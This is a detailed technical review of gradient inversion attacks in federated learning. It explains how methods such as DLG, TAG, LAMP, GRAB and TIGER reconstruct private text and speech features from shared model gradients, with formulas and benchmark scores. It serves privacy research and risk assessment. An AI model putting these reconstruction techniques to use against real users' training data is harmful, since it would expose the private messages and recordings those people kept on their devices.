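# Gradient inversion attacks on text and audio in federated learning

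## Federated learning and how a gradient can reveal its data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices or inside separate organisations. The usual example is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Each phone improves the model slightly using its owner's typing, then sends only the changes, as a long list of numbers, to a central computer that combines the lists from many phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. By 2019 Google was using it in the Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it in the QuickType keyboard and the voice classifier for "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019).

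Federated learning is meant to protect privacy by keeping what users type or record on their devices. A gradient inversion attack tries to reconstruct that data from the gradients the devices send out. Researchers developed these attacks mainly on images, but text and speech behave differently, sometimes in ways that make the attack easier.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights they exchanged might hold sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project went no further. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) presents the case as a warning against both underestimating and overestimating risk. It adds that Swedish regulators have since become more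 open to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

### A round of training

The devices or organisations that hold data are the clients, and the computer that coordinates them is the server. Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks a sample of eligible clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
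2. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, perhaps dropping clients that are too slow.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

When the clients are phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Any one phone will probably take part only once. A federation of organisations has perhaps 2 to 100 clients, each of which may join every round. An observer of a hospital federation could therefore collect many updates computed on the same records.

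What the update contains depends on the protocol. Training a neural network means lowering its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and a training step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simpler protocol, FedSGD, client k computes one gradient gₖ, averaged over its nₖ local examples, and sends it. The server then takes the step for everyone:

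w_new = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

Here w denotes the model's weights, η is the step size, and n is the total number of examples across all clients, so clients with more data count more.

In FedAvg, each client takes many training steps locally and sends its final weights to the server, which averages them. A client that splits its nₖ examples into batches of size B and passes over them E times takes E · nₖ / B steps. With 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes, the client takes 240 steps before sending anything back. McMahan and colleagues designed the method to save bandwidth, and it reduced the number of communication rounds they needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

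This difference matters a lot to an attacker. A FedSGD update is a single gradient computed at weights the server sent out, whereas a FedAvg update is a sum of many gradients, all but the first computed at intermediate weights that only the client has seen.

In the paper that named federated learning, McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. They also described a leak from text in a footnote. If a model represents text only by which words occur in it, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

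### Who can see an update

The server is the obvious potential attacker, since clients send their updates to it. The literature classifies attackers by what they are willing to do. *TIGER* (2026), an attack on text models, uses the standard division between honest-but-curious and malicious servers. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and only analyses the updates it receives, while a malicious server changes the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more.

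The malicious server can recover far more, but a client might detect its tampering by inspecting the model. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this threat. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, judge such attacks impractical because clients can detect them easily. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing Doubt*, call malicious servers and clients realistic and criticize surveys for neglecting them. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (2023) takes a middle position. It assumes a server that turns malicious only occasionally, reasoning that a company such as Google is under too much scrutiny to cheat for long.

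Someone who intercepts the traffic between client and server could run the same analysis as an honest-but-curious server. *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2023) names such an eavesdropper as a possible attacker on voice data.

Another client sees less than the server does, because it receives only the shared model in the rounds it joins and never anyone else's individual update. A client that joins two rounds in a row can subtract one model from the next, but the difference shows only the combined effect of everyone's data. Some systems also restrict the server through secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of many clients' updates.

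### Why a gradient carries its input

The leak is easiest to see in a linear layer, also known as a fully connected layer. Such a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W and adds a bias b, giving the output y = xW + b. During training the client works out how the loss L changes with each number in y. Call this list the output gradient. Each weight joins one input number to one output number, and its own gradient is the product of that input number and the gradient at that output. For the whole layer,

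∂L/∂W = xᵀ · ∂L/∂y

or in words, the weight gradient equals the transposed input times the output gradient. The bias is simply added to the output, so the bias gradient is the output gradient itself.

Suppose the input is (2, −1) and the output gradient is (0.5, 1). The weight gradient then has four entries:

| | Output 1 (bias gradient 0.5) | Output 2 (bias gradient 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 |
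| Input 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The client sends these four numbers and the two bias gradients. Dividing either column by its bias gradient (0.5 for the first, 1 for the second) gives the input, (2, −1), so the attacker needs only one non-zero bias gradient. The attacker doesn't have to search for the input or guess what the rest of the network does. If the layer has no bias, the proportions of the input still leak, because every column is a multiple of the input.

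Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that an attacker can compute a network's input exactly from the gradient of a single example if the network begins with linear layers and the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's output has at least one non-zero entry.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient no longer recovers an input when the gradients are averaged over several examples. If we add a second example with input (1, 3) and output gradient (1.5, 1), the two weight gradients sum to a matrix with rows (2.5, 3) and (4, 2), and the bias gradients sum to (2, 2). Division now gives (1.25, 2) from the first column and (1.5, 1) from the second. Neither result is an original input. The first is a quarter of one input plus three quarters of the other, and the second is half of each. Averaging instead of summing halves every gradient but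 doesn't change these results. The attacker knows that the inputs are mixed but not in what proportions, because those depend on each example's output gradient, which the client never sends separately.

*SPEAR* (2024) showed that an attacker can recover a whole batch exactly from the gradient of a fully connected network with ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Researchers had previously believed this was impossible. At the start of training, about half the entries of the output gradient are zero, and only a correct guess at the proportions in which the inputs were mixed restores those zeros. The attack therefore tries many candidate unmixings and keeps those that produce the most zeros. It recovered batches of up to about 25 full-sized photographs exactly, in around a minute per batch. The computation required grows exponentially with the batch size, a problem that *SPEAR++*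 (2025) largely relieved with better algorithms for the unmixing step. The same product form also limits the rank of the gradient, and the exact attacks on text depend on that limit.

### Gradient matching, as first done on images

Networks for images rarely begin with a linear layer. They usually begin with convolutions, small filters that slide across the picture, and simple division does not invert those. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, found a method that needs no particular kind of layer. The attacker has the model, so they can compute the gradient that any made-up picture would produce. The procedure runs as follows:

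1. Start from random noise as a dummy input x′ and a random dummy label y′.
2. Run the dummy data through the model and compute their gradient.
3. Measure the distance between the dummy gradient and the real one.
4. Hold the model fixed and adjust the dummy data to shrink that distance.
5. Repeat until the gradients agree.

Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the weights, this attack adjusts the data to match a gradient. Step 4 takes the derivative of a gradient, so the model must be smooth enough to differentiate twice. Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in their test network with smooth sigmoid ones and removed its strides, the jumps by which filters skip pixels. They also left the weights at random starting values. Under these conditions, they recovered small pictures of digits, objects and faces almost perfectly, with only a few stray pixels.

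The search stalled on batches because the averaged gradient is the same whatever order the pictures are in, and even eight pictures have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Updating one dummy picture at a time fixed this, though larger batches still took more iterations.

*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker does not need to search for the label, because it can be read from the gradient of a single example. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient at each final output is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative entry.

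Most later attacks minimise some version of the same objective:

D( gradient of the dummy data, observed gradient ) + λ · R( dummy input )

D is a distance, R is a prior that penalises implausible inputs, and λ sets the weight of the prior. Zhu and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance and no prior. The L1 distance, which adds up absolute differences, is less sensitive to a few extreme entries. Cosine distance compares only directions. If the observed gradient is (3, 4) and the dummy gradient is (0.3, 0.4), the squared distance is 20.25 and the L1 distance is 6.3, but the cosine distance is zero because both gradients point in the same direction.

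Geiping and colleagues chose cosine distance because it compares the direction of gradients and ignores their size. Gradients shrink as a model learns, so their size mostly reflects how far training has come, while their direction still depends on the particular example. For the regulariser R, they used total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation is higher for speckled noise than for smooth areas with clean edges, so penalising it pushes the search towards images that look like photographs. They also replaced the original optimiser, L-BFGS, with Adam, and gave it only the signs of the gradient.

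A small test measured how much each change contributed, using ten small images and a trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The full method scored 20.1 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the original in which higher is better. Going back to the squared distance cut this to 15.1, and going back to L-BFGS cut it to 5.1. Removing total variation, the smoothness prior, lowered the score by less than 0.2, well within the margin of error. On a small untrained network of the kind that Zhu and colleagues had attacked, the new method did worse than the original, scoring 18 decibels compared with 46.

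The new method worked to a degree on realistic networks. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network, but the quality varied greatly. Two images of fish came out clearly, while a black swan hardly came out at all. When they reconstructed 100 small images from their averaged gradient, most were unrecognisable, but a handful still showed what the picture was.

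### How well the image results have held up

Later work has been less alarming. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some attacks rely on strong assumptions, such as the attacker knowing the labels, and weaken substantially without them. *SoK* (2024), a systematic review, adds that many demonstrations used models specially initialised or designed to make reconstruction look good, and that real updates come after several passes over local data.

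Guo and colleagues derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error in which one term grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped matching objective, which deep networks do not have, so the bound is more useful for explaining the trend than for predicting the error. Their experiments showed the same trend, and trained models leaked less than untrained ones.

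The papers seem to contradict each other on FedAvg. Geiping and colleagues reported that even 100 local steps did not impair the reconstruction of an image, while Guo and colleagues concluded that practical FedAvg by itself resists gradient matching. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. The 100-step result was for a single image, an untrained network and an attacker who knew the number of steps. Every step there repeated information about the same image, whereas a client that trains on many different batches mixes information about far more data into its update.

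The most recent of these assessments, by Valadi and colleagues, is also the least favorable to the attacker. They note that the core objective has hardly changed since 2019. They attacked a range of modern image classifiers and object detectors, and judged reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server improbable in up-to-date configurations, even when the gradient comes from a single image. They left out attacks that use a second model trained on similar data. Such attacks often produce better pictures, but it is hard to tell how much of the picture came from the gradient and how much from what the second model learned in training. The same problem arises when an attack on text uses a language model to clean up the reconstructed text.

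Their conclusion covers only images, and they say it is still an open question whether it applies to other kinds of data. There is good reason to think it doesn't apply to text, because text input has a different structure.

### What is different about text

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of vectors. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector it stores for that token. It usually combines this with a second vector that encodes the token's position, since otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same set of vectors. The resulting vectors, one per token, enter the first self-attention layer, where each position gathers information from others.

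In a transformer encoder such as BERT, every position attends to the whole text. In a decoder such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, a position attends only to itself and the positions before it. Later tokens therefore cannot affect earlier positions, so an attacker can check a guess at a decoder's text from left to right, one token at a time.

Self-attention begins with three linear layers (query, key and value), so the identity from the worked example applies to them. But the input has one row per token, so a ten-token sentence acts as a batch of ten, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns a blend of its tokens even when the batch size is one.

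The finite vocabulary also hinders the attacker. Gradient matching relies on small adjustments, which work for images because a picture is still recognisable when a pixel is slightly too bright. Text does not allow such adjustments, since no token lies halfway between "Tuesday" and "Thursday". Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning To Invert* that matching gradients for text is strictly a discrete search, and that attackers get around this by adjusting embeddings freely and then replacing each with the nearest token's embedding. The result may be the wrong word altogether.

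But an attacker can also search a finite list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, far too many to try, but testing each token separately at each position takes only 500,000 checks. *DAGER* (2024) does this with a span test, which checks whether a candidate embedding fits the gradient, and it recovered whole batches of text almost without error. Photographs allow no comparable shortcut because their pixels have no list of allowed combinations.

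An attack may recover every word of a sentence but not their order. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "weather is nice" and "nice weather is", which can match the observed gradient about equally well. Total variation doesn't help here, because neighbouring words have no reason to have similar embeddings, so *LAMP* instead uses a language model to assess how natural the text sounds. Text also varies in length, whereas an image classifier usually takes pictures of one size. A message may have three tokens or three hundred, and an attacker who matches gradients has to choose the number of dummy tokens before starting.

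Because a reconstruction can have the right words in the wrong order, papers on text usually report several scores from the ROUGE family. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words, ROUGE-2 the overlap in pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the original is "the meeting starts at noon" and the attack returns "the meeting at noon starts":

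| Score | What matches | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | all five words | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| ROUGE-2 | "the meeting" and "at noon", out of four pairs | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | "the meeting … at noon" | 4/5 = 0.8 |

When the two texts differ in length, the score can be the matching share of the original, the matching share of the reconstruction, or a balance of the two. The scores don't account for which words are private. An attack that returned "the meeting starts at nine" would score 0.8, 0.75 and 0.8, even though it missed the one detail somebody might have wanted to hide.

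### How speech enters a model

A microphone records a waveform, a rapid series of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 per second for speech. As Li and colleagues point out, speech models are usually trained on acoustic features condensed from the waveform rather than on the waveform itself, so a gradient inversion attack recovers the features at best.

A common feature is the mel-spectrogram. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency, and adds the energies within bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how finely people hear differences in pitch. The result is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. For the one-second voice commands that Li and colleagues used, the grid was about 32 by 32, which reduced the roughly 16,000 numbers in each recording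 to about 1,000.

Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) are computed by taking the logarithm of each frame's band energies and applying a discrete cosine transform, which re-expresses the result as a sum of smooth wave patterns. Normally only the first few dozen coefficients are kept.

Because a mel-spectrogram is a grid of continuous values, gradient matching carries over from images with few changes, including the use of total variation. The attacker has no vocabulary to search, but can't correct a rough guess by snapping it to the nearest token. Acoustic features also lack the fixed range that narrows the search for pixel values, and small errors in them can grow when they are converted back to sound. Both kinds of acoustic feature permanently discard information. The banding blurs fine differences in pitch, and the energies don't record phase, the alignment of the sound waves in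 time. Even an attacker who recovered a mel-spectrogram perfectly would have to estimate the phase to turn it into sound.

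## Searching for text by matching gradients

The first gradient inversion attack on text was the image attack with one step added. Zhu and colleagues tried it on BERT in the 2019 paper that introduced gradient matching. The attacker puts a random vector in each position of the text, then adjusts these dummy embeddings and a dummy label until their gradient matches the observed one. In the added final step, the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the model's embedding table and reads off the words.

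Zhu and colleagues used BERT's pre-training task, in which the model guesses hidden words (15% of each text), and left the weights at random values. They showed reconstructions of three sentences from a conference website. One began as a string of unrelated word pieces. The phrase "annual conference" appeared after 20 steps, and after 30 the text was almost identical to the original call for papers. They attributed the few mismatches in the finished texts to ambiguity in how words split into tokens.

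Three sentences are thin evidence, and guessing hidden words is a generous setting for the attacker. It gives away strictly more information than a yes-or-no classification task, as Balunović and colleagues point out. When they ran the same method on 100 short sentences, with a pre-trained BERT that was learning to classify them, it found most of the words but hardly any of the word pairs. It scored 59.3 on ROUGE-1 and 7.7 on ROUGE-2. (Papers on text usually give ROUGE scores out of 100.)

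### Where the image method breaks down

One weakness is that the result depends on the starting point. The matching objective has many local minima, and gradient descent settles into one near where it began, so attackers use a lot of computation to choose where to start. *TIGER*, a 2026 attack that also optimises embeddings, shows the effect clearly. On batches of four texts, with a little noise added to the gradient, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 54.9 when the starting vectors came from a distribution fitted to real text at each position, and 24.3 when every number in them was random and independent of the others.

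Balunović and colleagues also noticed that the dummy embedding vectors steadily got longer during the search. They suspect self-attention is the cause, because it compares vectors mainly through dot products. The search improves each vector's direction without controlling its length. This probably also makes the recovered word order less accurate, since the model adds a position vector to each token embedding, and the position vector has less effect as the embedding gets longer.

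Word order is the hardest part of the text to recover. The weight gradient of a linear layer is a sum of one contribution per token, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In an encoder such as BERT, word order therefore affects the gradient only through the position vectors. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks fail to restore the order because token embeddings dominate these position vectors.

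An example with two numbers per vector shows the problem. Let the embedding of "nice" be (4, 0) and that of "weather" be (0, 4), and let the position vectors be (0.2, 0) for the first position and (0, 0.2) for the second.

| Order | Input for "nice" | Input for "weather" |
|---|---|---|
| "weather nice" | (4, 0.2) | (0.2, 4) |
| "nice weather" | (4.2, 0) | (0, 4.2) |

Reversing the words changes no number by more than 0.2, whereas replacing one word with the other would change the numbers by about 4. Matching gradients therefore gives an attacker a strong signal about which words are present but a weak one about their order. This is why "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can fit an observed gradient about equally well.

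Gradient descent also has difficulty correcting a wrong word order. It would have to turn "nice" gradually into "weather" and "weather" into "nice", and the mixtures along the way may match the gradient worse than either order does. Because the position vectors matter so much, they may also help in designing a defence. *Gradient Inversion of Text-Modal Data in Distributed Learning* (2025) studies how they influence attacks and derives a partial countermeasure.

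### TAG: a different distance

In *TAG*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept the same search but changed how it measures the gap between the two gradients. They had noticed that in many language models, including pre-trained ones, most gradient entries are close to zero and a few are large. The squared distance that Zhu and colleagues used therefore depends mostly on the large entries.

Suppose the dummy gradient is wrong by 1 in a single entry and by 0.01 in each of 1,000 others. The squared distance is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the single entry accounts for about nine-tenths of it. The L1 distance is 1 + 10 = 11, and the thousand small errors now dominate. TAG adds such an L1 term to the Euclidean distance for each layer:

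D = Σₗ ( ‖g′ₗ − gₗ‖₂ + αₗ · ‖g′ₗ − gₗ‖₁ )

Here gₗ is the observed gradient of layer l and g′ₗ is the dummy gradient. The factor αₗ shrinks from the first layer to the last, so the layers nearest the private text get the most weight.

Deng and colleagues also introduced measurements of how well the attacks recovered text. On 100 sentences, TAG scored about 2.7 times as high as the original attack on ROUGE-2 and about 1.5 times as high on the other measures. Their best-known figure, 88.9% of tokens recovered, comes from a single example sentence in which TAG recovered eight of nine tokens. Averaged over three datasets, it recovered 41% of the tokens from the standard 12-layer BERT, with a ROUGE-2 of only 7.8. The new distance therefore helped recover words but mostly not their order.

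In the same experiments, the share of text recovered varied with passage length, pre-training and vocabulary. On a six-layer BERT with random weights, TAG recovered 34% of the tokens in sentences of about ten words and 23% in passages of about fifty. Pre-trained weights raised the figure for the short sentences to 49%, whereas Guo and colleagues found that trained models leaked less with images. TAG recovered 55% of tokens with a vocabulary of 21,128 tokens and 34% with one of 30,522. That comparison is hard to interpret because the smaller vocabulary came from a Chinese version of BERT and the sentences were English, so it probably also changed how the words were split.

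### LAMP: adding a language model and rearranging the words

Balunović and colleagues designed LAMP (2022) to address the problem of word order. It alternates between a continuous stage, which adjusts embeddings as before, and a discrete stage, which reorders tokens and uses a second language model to help score the results.

The continuous stage minimises a gradient distance plus a penalty on the length of the embeddings:

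L_rec = L_grad + α_reg · ( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖ − (1/V) Σⱼ ‖eⱼ‖ )²

The xᵢ are the n dummy embeddings and the eⱼ are the V embeddings in the model's vocabulary. The penalty is zero when the dummy embeddings and the vocabulary embeddings have the same average length. It constrains only the average, so one dummy embedding can still be too long if another is too short.

The attacker can use either TAG's distance or a cosine distance for L_grad. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine between the dummy and observed gradients, averaged over the layers. Neither distance was better in every case.

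After a run of continuous steps, the discrete stage makes random changes to the current text. It may

- swap two tokens,
- move one token to another place,
- move a run of neighbouring tokens, or
- move the beginning of the text to the end.

Each change produces a candidate, and the attacker needs a way to compare it with the current best. The gradient distance alone barely distinguishes between orders, so LAMP also asks how likely the text would be in ordinary English. GPT-2 supplies the answer, because it assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. LAMP turns these probabilities into one number:

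L_lm = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Balunović and colleagues call this number perplexity, although the usual definition of perplexity is its exponential. Natural text gets a low value. Dividing by n keeps long texts from looking worse merely because they contain more tokens. A candidate replaces the current best text if it has a lower value of

L_rec + α_lm · L_lm

Suppose "nice weather is" matches the gradient slightly better than "weather is nice", with an L_rec of 0.29 against 0.30. If GPT-2 gives tokens a typical probability of 0.1 in the natural sentence and 0.01 in the scrambled one, L_lm is 2.3 and 4.6 respectively. With α_lm at 0.1, the totals are 0.53 for "weather is nice" and 0.75 for "nice weather is", so the attack chooses the natural order. If α_lm were much larger, the attack would favour fluent sentences that match the gradient poorly.

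The best arrangement becomes the starting point for the next continuous stage, so a successful swap can move the search out of a local minimum that gradient descent could not escape by itself. In the main tests, each round consisted of 75 continuous steps followed by 200 candidate rearrangements, and the attack stopped after 2,000 continuous steps in total. The attack began by drawing 500 random sets of embeddings, keeping the one whose gradient matched best, and then trying 500 reorderings of it.

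### What LAMP recovered

The tests used three collections of English sentences with binary labels. CoLA contains example sentences from linguistics books, labelled as grammatical or not. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain film reviews labelled positive or negative. Balunović and colleagues attacked 100 sentences from each collection, using the gradient of a pre-trained 12-layer BERT. The attacker knew each sentence's label and length, which is a mild assumption for a single short sentence because an attacker could try all the possibilities. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for a batch size of one.

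| | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length in words | 5–9 | 3–13 | 14–27 |
| Original method | 59.3 / 7.7 | 65.4 / 17.7 | 38.6 / 1.4 |
| TAG | 78.9 / 10.2 | 75.6 / 18.9 | 60.3 / 3.5 |
| LAMP, cosine distance | 89.6 / 51.9 | 88.8 / 56.9 | 64.7 / 16.3 |

On CoLA, LAMP scored about eleven points higher than TAG on single words, but it recovered five times as many word pairs. The gain was much less useful on the longer reviews. One called a film "a well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship". TAG returned "the friendship taken and lovely a made often depiction of well mysteries", and LAMP returned "a well often made - and lovely depiction mysteries of mysteries of friendship". A reader could get the gist from LAMP's version but would have to guess the wording.

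Larger batches also lowered the scores. With four CoLA sentences per gradient, the cosine version fell to 55.2 on ROUGE-1 and 14.5 on ROUGE-2. The version with TAG's distance scored higher, at 66.2 and 21.8, though it had been slightly worse on single sentences. On Rotten Tomatoes, the best ROUGE-2 at this batch size was 4.2. These batch scores may be slightly too low because, according to Feng and colleagues, Balunović and colleagues compared the recovered sentences with the originals in order, although the gradient of a batch doesn't reveal that order.

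LAMP also worked in a small test of FedAvg. A client took four training steps, each on one CoLA sentence, and sent only the overall change in weights. The attack scored 66.5 on ROUGE-1 and 21.0 on ROUGE-2, almost the same as for one gradient averaged over four sentences. This is probably because adapting a pre-trained language model normally uses a tiny step size. The weights hardly move between steps, so the sum of the four gradients is close to what the client would have sent under FedSGD. But a real client might take far more than four steps.

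LAMP scored 93.9 on ROUGE-1 against a six-layer BERT, higher than against the 12-layer one, although Deng and colleagues had found that small models leaked less and suggested that they might be safer. After the 12-layer BERT had trained on CoLA for two epochs (full passes over the data), TAG's ROUGE-1 halved to 40.2, while LAMP with the cosine distance still scored 85.8. LAMP with TAG's distance dropped as far as TAG did. Since only the cosine distance ignores the size of the gradients, TAG's drop was probably due more to its choice of distance than to any protection from training.

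### How much came from the gradient

GPT-2 can write fluent English without using any gradient, so it may have supplied some of LAMP's output. To check how much, Balunović and colleagues removed one component of LAMP at a time and repeated the test on single CoLA sentences.

| Version of LAMP | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with cosine distance | 89.6 | 51.9 |
| Without the language model | 86.7 | 26.6 |
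| Without rearranging tokens | 86.6 | 29.6 |
| Rearranging only at the end | 87.4 | 28.6 |
| Without the embedding-length penalty | 84.5 | 38.0 |
| With plain Euclidean distance | 69.4 | 30.1 |

Removing GPT-2 lowered ROUGE-1 by three points and halved ROUGE-2. The words therefore came almost entirely from the gradient, and GPT-2 mainly helped put them in order. This makes the reconstruction more trustworthy than one in which the second model invents content, but the word order may be wrong when the same words can form several natural sentences. For example, "Anna owes Peter money" and "Peter owes Anna money" are equally good English, so a language model has little basis for choosing between them.

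Rearranging tokens without the language model gave a slightly lower ROUGE-2 than not rearranging them (26.6 against 29.6). Random swaps judged by the gradient alone apparently hurt the search as often as they helped. Rearranging only at the end of the attack, instead of throughout, gave about the same ROUGE-2 as not rearranging.

LAMP's reliance on GPT-2 also limits it in practice, because GPT-2 has to split text into the same tokens as the model under attack. Balunović and colleagues used a copy of GPT-2 trained with BERT's tokeniser. An attacker facing a model with a different tokeniser would need a language model that uses the same one.

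*Beyond Gradient and Priors in Privacy Attacks* instead looks for extra information inside the attacked model. It supplements ordinary gradient matching with the inputs to BERT's pooler layer, which sits between the transformer and the final classifier. FILM, which appeared in the same year as LAMP, relies more heavily on a language model, using it to assemble sentences from a list of words.

### GRAB: training with dropout and frozen embeddings

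The tests of the original method, TAG and LAMP all simplified language model training. They switched off dropout, a common technique that disables a random subset of a network's units at each training step to keep the network from memorising its data. They also trained the embedding table, although clients can freeze it so that its values stay fixed and it produces no gradient. In October 2024, Feng and colleagues first presented GRAB, an attack for training with dropout on and embeddings frozen.

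Dropout complicates gradient matching because the client's gradient comes from a network with some units missing, and the attacker doesn't know which. Even the correct text would then produce a different gradient on the attacker's copy of the network. In GRAB, the attacker starts with a random guess at the pattern of missing units, called the dropout mask, and adjusts it together with the embeddings and labels. A real mask contains only zeros and ones, but GRAB lets each entry take any value in between so that gradient descent can work on it.

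To order the words, GRAB uses beam search instead of the language model and LAMP's random swaps. It goes through the positions in order, keeping four versions of the text. At each position, it tries every token recovered for that sentence, computes the gradient distance for each result, and keeps the four best. The next round of adjusting embeddings then starts from the ordered text. In the main tests, the attack ran for up to five rounds, each with 2,000 continuous steps followed by five passes of beam search.

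An attacker who doesn't know the length of each sentence can include the padding token among the choices. When a client trains on several sentences at once, its software adds this token to the shorter ones until they match the longest. If beam search puts the padding token at some position, the recovered sentence can end there, so the attacker needs to know only the length of the longest sentence in the batch.

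For single CoLA sentences and a 12-layer BERT, with dropout on and embeddings frozen, the scores were:

| Attack | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMP, cosine distance | 75.9 | 36.4 |
| GRAB without the learned mask | 76.9 | 49.5 |
| GRAB with the learned mask | 87.7 | 64.3 |

Without the learned mask, GRAB recovered barely more words than LAMP but scored 13 points higher on ROUGE-2. Learning the mask added another 11 points on ROUGE-1 and 15 on ROUGE-2. The mask matters more in deeper models, which have more dropout layers. On a 24-layer BERT, learning it raised ROUGE-1 from 64.6 to 84.8.

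GRAB orders its tokens by gradient distance alone and still recovers more pairs than LAMP, so the gradient evidently carries usable information about order in short sentences. LAMP's ablation had suggested that the gradient contains too little of this information, because rearranging tokens by gradient distance alone failed there. The random swaps it used were probably too crude to exploit the information.

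For example, one batch included the CoLA sentences "was the child running to the car?" and "mary is shorter than five feet." LAMP with the cosine distance returned "mary is trailer? inventor the car?" for the first, which contains words from both sentences. GRAB returned "was running to the car the child?" for the first and recovered the second exactly.

When Feng and colleagues withheld the labels and individual sentence lengths from the attacker, GRAB's scores barely changed. At a batch size of two, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 80.7 without this knowledge and 79.3 with it. Fixing the lengths can even hurt, since the attack may recover a long sentence in a slot meant for a short one and have to truncate it. Scores fell as batches grew. Without the labels or individual lengths, ROUGE-1 was 53.8 and ROUGE-2 was 30.9 at 32 sentences, and they fell to 39.7 and 13.6 at 128.

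Feng and colleagues compared each original with every recovered sentence and kept the best match. The same recovered sentence can therefore count for more than one original, which inflates the batch scores. At a batch size of 32, GRAB unexpectedly scored only 31.9 on ROUGE-1 with dropout off and embeddings trainable, compared with 54.9 in the supposedly harder setting (with labels and lengths known). Perhaps the adjustable mask gives the search extra freedom that helps it fit a batch. The results don't support the idea that ordinary dropout protects text from an attacker who accounts for it.

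### Searching over tokens, and newer models

FET, an attack published at COLING 2025, optimises discrete tokens directly instead of continuous embeddings. Each candidate is a real text whose gradient the attacker can compare with the observed one, so the attack doesn't need a final step that rounds embeddings to tokens and might pick the wrong word. However, any discrete search loses the small adjustments that gradient matching relies on.

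*TIGER* keeps the continuous search but changes its target. In TAG, LAMP, GRAB and the original method, the dummy text has to reproduce the gradient itself, which requires guessing the label and computing second derivatives through the whole network. *TIGER* instead uses the fact that the columns of an attention layer's weight gradient are combinations of the vectors that entered the layer. The true vectors therefore lie in the space spanned by these columns, as long as the text has fewer tokens than each vector has entries and the output gradients are sufficiently varied. DAGER tests individual tokens against this space, whereas *TIGER* moves dummy embeddings towards it, in the first 15 layers at once, and then looks up the nearest tokens. It runs this search from 500 starting points and keeps the best result. The attacker needs to know the batch size and text lengths, but not the labels.

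The same work also tests LAMP on a newer encoder, EmbeddingGemma, which has about 300 million parameters, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. LAMP was carefully tuned and used the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a much stronger language model than GPT-2. On single passages, it scored 9.8 on ROUGE-1, compared with 90.8 for *TIGER*. Even 9.8 may overstate what LAMP recovered, because common words such as "the" can match by chance, which is more likely when there is more text to compare. LAMP's score rose to 23.3 when the batch grew to sixteen passages, whereas a working attack should do worse on larger batches.

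The failure also suggests that LAMP's weak point on newer models is the continuous stage. A language model can put words in order, but it can't do much if the search hasn't found them. *SOMP* (2026) instead says that early text attacks are limited to short texts or gradients averaged over few examples because they rely heavily on external language models. That fits LAMP's results on Rotten Tomatoes, but a better language model evidently doesn't remove the limit.

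LAMP is also hard to apply to decoders, which train by predicting the next token. It assumes that the attacker knows the labels, but in next-token prediction the labels are the text itself, shifted by one place, so giving them to the attacker would reveal the text. A version that did not use labels scored zero on Gemma 3, even for a single text. LAMP's results on BERT classifiers are therefore a poor guide to the threat it poses to the models now used to generate text.

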